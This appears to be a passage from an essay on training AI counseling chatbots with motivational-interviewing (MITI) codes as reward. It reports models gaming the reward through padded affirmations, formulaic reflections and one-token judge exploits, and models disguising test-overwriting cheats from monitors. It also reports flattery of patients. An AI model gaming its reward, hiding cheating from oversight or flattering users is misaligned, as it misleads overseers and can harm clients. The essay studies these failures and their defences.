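| GPT-4 (Steenstra and colleagues) | 1.86 | 63% | 94% |
| Human counselors in the same 12 sessions | 1.87 | 52% | 96% |
| Ten models (Jha and colleagues) | above 2.8 | 96% | not given |
| Human expert | 1.2 | 39% | not given |
| Three fine-tuned models (Hu and colleagues) | 1.1 to 1.3 | 24% to 31% | 72% to 78% |
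| Human counselors in 30 sessions | 1.4 | 37% | 73% |

Moyers and colleagues dropped the adherent share from the current MITI because they found it misleading, and the sessions from Hu and colleagues show how it misleads. The fine-tuned models matched the human counselors on it, yet they used Persuade more often, 2.3 to 3.8 times per session against 1.6. Their sessions were also only about a third as long, at around 18 exchanges against 58, so they persuaded without permission in 13% to 21% of exchanges, compared with 3% for the humans. Affirmations made up the difference. The models affirmed the client 11 to 14 times per session and the human counselors about 3 times, which works out at roughly two exchanges in three against one in 18. (The models' replies were longer, which left room for more codes in each.)

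The three strikes rule evidently did not hold that number down. Perhaps the models varied their compliments enough to pass, or perhaps the coders were lenient. In *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (2025), a model for dietary counseling also produced significantly more affirmations than two human counselors did. None of these models was rewarded for affirming people, so a reward that gave a point for each Affirm would strengthen an already excessive habit.

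### Skill or an easy test?

Some evidence suggests that the models have real skill. When Steenstra and colleagues asked 40 members of the public to rate single replies for sense, empathy and safety, GPT-4's replies averaged 5.5 out of 7 and the human counselors' averaged 4.4. The comparison favors GPT-4 because its replies were written prose, while the counselors' were transcribed speech that included fillers such as "you know". Eight people with professional MI experience then played clients in full conversations with a GPT-4 counselor, and their ratings were well above the midpoint of the scale. In *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 was slightly worse than human therapists on user-perceived quality but handled advice better.

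The counts still look like an easy test for a language model. A human counselor has a second or two to rephrase what a client half said, while also listening and worrying about the time. Few people can do this without practice, so the count of complex reflections separates trained counselors from untrained ones. A language model can easily rephrase a passage and add a little meaning. Huang and colleagues increased GPT-4's reflections and reduced its inappropriate advice just by rewriting the prompt. The human expert's 39% is one point below the MITI's threshold for fair practice, and it would be strange to conclude from these percentages that ten chatbots were more than twice as good at listening.

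The experts who played clients found faults that the high counts did not reflect. They complained that GPT-4 relied too much on complex reflections, and one said that overusing them makes the speaker feel that the other person isn't listening. GPT-4 also assumed that some clients had a drinking problem before asking them about it, and it tended to end the conversation as soon as a client accepted any small change, without helping them plan it. In the 12 coded sessions, these faults could not affect the client's replies, because those came from the original recordings, in which a good human counselor had kept the conversation going.

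High starting scores also affect what training would reward, since only differences among the candidate replies count. If 15 of 16 candidates already contain a complex reflection, the ranking depends mostly on other differences, such as an extra compliment or a reminder that the choice is the client's. So the better a model already is at the easy part of the code, the more training rewards it for padding its replies.

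### What models do to a judge

So far the judge has applied the code correctly. It can also make mistakes that a model learns to exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias is the part of the judge's score that comes from features other than quality, such as length, flattery and self-certification, where the reply claims to be good. For example, a counselor might say "I want to honor your autonomy here" without doing anything to respect the client's autonomy. Training becomes reward hacking when it raises the average bias instead of the true quality.

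In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model to write the next line of everyday dialogues. A copy of the same model compared each line with what the person had really said next and scored it for similar meaning and complete information. The reward rose throughout training as the model learned to write very long replies, repeat details of the conversation back as needless confirmation, ask superfluous clarifying questions, copy recent turns word for word, and offer several possible replies in parentheses. When the researchers filtered out the simpler tricks and added a score for length, the model found others.

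Two people then compared the models' lines with the real ones without knowing which was which. They preferred the model's line 36.5% of the time before training and never after training with the judge. For models trained directly on the real lines, without the judge, they preferred the model's line just under half the time.

Those tricks would do even better under the MITI, because its rules assign codes to several of them. Copying the client's last words is close to a Simple Reflection. A needless clarifying question is at worst coded as a Question, and it may pass as Seeking Collaboration if it begins with "Would it be all right if". Gandhi and colleagues could call the scores mistakes, but a judge that credits an empty reflection under the MITI may be following the manual.

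A more capable judge helps but still has limits. The same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that Gandhi and colleagues could not afford to use in training. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether three leading models of the time could tell if a line of conversation came from a person or a machine. They were right 42% to 51% of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers used such a judge as a reward for a companion chatbot, the reward kept rising while the chatbot's replies became strange.

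### Which remedies hold up

A developer can keep the MITI's global scores out of the reward and have someone occasionally rate whole sessions on them. This is a reasonable way to catch a counselor that pushes clients, but a poor way to catch one that flatters them or avoids difficult subjects. In CASAA's role-plays, Denise's counselor met both reflection thresholds but got a 2 on every global score. The global scores would not have caught the excess affirmations in the study by Hu and colleagues, because the fine-tuned models averaged between 3.6 and 4.0 on the technical and relational scores, about the same as the human counselors. A counselor that avoids everything uncomfortable may also do well on Softening Sustain Talk, because coders give the benefit of the doubt when no sustain talk appears.

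**Fresh human coders.** People who have never seen the model's training can notice a phrase that the judge no longer flags. Chen and colleagues sensibly hid the judge's scores and the source of each reply from their three coders until all the coding was done. The coders still disagreed, and the one who credited pushy replies gave an average persistence score of 2.02 out of 3, against 1.42 and 1.23 from the others. A developer who had hired only that coder would have concluded that a pushy model was doing well. Coders who stick to the manual also miss what it leaves out, so it would be worth asking them, for example, whether the information was right and whether the reply was so generic that it would have suited any client.

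Taking a vote among judges reduces random error, but a trick that fools one judge often fools the others. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a training run collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing only openers such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge marked as correct. Some strong judges accepted these empty replies more than 60% of the time, and larger judges were often more vulnerable. Neither majority voting nor asking the judge to reason first was a reliable defense. Retraining the judge on 20,000 examples that contained only an opening sentence and were labeled as wrong cut the false passes to almost zero, even for openers that were not among the examples.

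These were reasoning problems with known answers, so the result may not carry over fully. In the counseling version, a developer would collect hundreds of replies in which "It sounds like" introduces nothing new, have MI trainers label them as uncoded, and train the judge on them. After further training, the counselor would learn another way to raise its score, and the developer would have to repeat the process.

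*Rubric Dropout* (2026), from Scale AI, scored medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria and hid a random part of each list at every training step, so that the model never optimized against the same list for long. A stronger judge that took no part in training rated the resulting answers up to 3% higher on one benchmark and 7% higher on another, and hiding 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. The benefit might be smaller for a plain sum of code points. If the developer hides each code 40% of the time, a padded turn worth 6 points still earns more on average (3.6) than a single good reflection worth 2 (1.2).

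If the training judge's average score rises by 1.5 points while the stronger second judge's rises by 0.4, most of the improvement is probably bias. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair faulty criteria before training starts, which complements fixes made during training. For the MITI, a repaired criterion could deny credit for autonomy phrases attached to an instruction.

**Context-aware scoring.** The Echo-N1 researchers trained two judges to recognize human-sounding chatbot lines, one that saw each line in isolation and one that also saw the dialogue. Both were about 90% accurate on the ordinary test. On a set of especially deceptive lines, the judge without context was still 91% accurate, while the judge with context was only 31% accurate. Despite its higher accuracy, the judge without context failed as a reward, because the chatbot learned to sound natural while ignoring what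 the user had said. The judge with context gave a better balance and was the only one the researchers considered usable.

They also trained that judge on scrambled conversations, replacing the user's last message with one from a different dialogue. Swapping messages this way would expose a formulaic reflection. If the reply to Ray fits equally well after a message from someone who wants to exercise more, it should not count as a reflection of what Ray said.

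A developer can add a detector for gaming and subtract points when it fires. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tried this mainly on a coding task in which the model could cheat by overwriting the tests. With simple penalties, most of the training runs still ended in cheating, and the model learned to disguise it. When a judge monitored the runs, the share of cheating answers that came with a reassuring explanation rose from 5% to 29%. Heavier penalties suppressed more cheating but also led to more evasion. Simulated detectors that erred at random did as well as or better than real ones of similar or higher accuracy, because a model can't learn to exploit random mistakes.

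They also tested a medical chatbot that could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, and a carefully designed penalty reduced the flattery. A penalty for Persuade would need the same care. The difference between Persuade and Giving Information can be as small as "for you" against "for most people in your situation", so a model under a heavy penalty would soon give Ray the same advice, reworded as what most people in his situation should do.

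**Comparison with real outcomes.** This is the only remedy that can show that the code itself is wrong. A developer has to randomly assign clients to different versions of the model and check how many have changed their behavior months later. Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% would take about 1,600 clients per version at the usual statistical standards, which is difficult for a clinic but not for a popular chatbot. For tutoring, a delayed test of students is quicker and cheaper. Developers should use the results to decide whether to release a version or revise the code, but should keep them out of the reward for the reasons given earlier.

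### Is a detailed code harder to game than user ratings?

There is a good case that MITI coding is a safer reward than user ratings. A user rates a counselor while the counselor is influencing them, and may give high marks to flattery or to a therapist who says that one more dose won't hurt. The MITI gives no credit for generic praise or agreement. Its rules are public, and most ways of exploiting them leave traces in the text, so a developer can count how often "It's up to you" appears per hundred replies. A text search would not reveal that users had come to expect less of the counselor. The damage from gaming the MITI also tends to be milder. A model that games the reflection count mostly becomes tiresome, whereas Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to encourage drug use when users rewarded it.

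On the other hand, every extra rule gives a model another requirement it can meet literally without practicing better. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained on detailed criteria wrote long evaluations of their own answers to impress the judge, and *RubricArmor* cites a finding that models can meet the letter of a list while the overall answer gets worse. Users are also better than any code at noticing some failures. Ray knows whether he has started to think his wife is right, and he will be irritated by the fifth sentence that begins "It sounds like", while a judge may give it full marks. A code also has the same gaps in every conversation, so a trick that works in one will work in the others, whereas users differ in what fools them.

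How dangerous the milder failure is depends on the user. Ray would waste an evening on a hollow counselor. For the woman who asked about stopping tomorrow, a reply that reflects her concern but omits the risk of seizures could be fatal, and she might well give it five stars. Her case needs a rule that some questions must get a correct answer at once, which neither the MITI nor a rating button provides. For ordinary irritation, a developer can leave users' ratings out of the reward and still read the low ones, because people will complain about a counselor that keeps repeating their own words.
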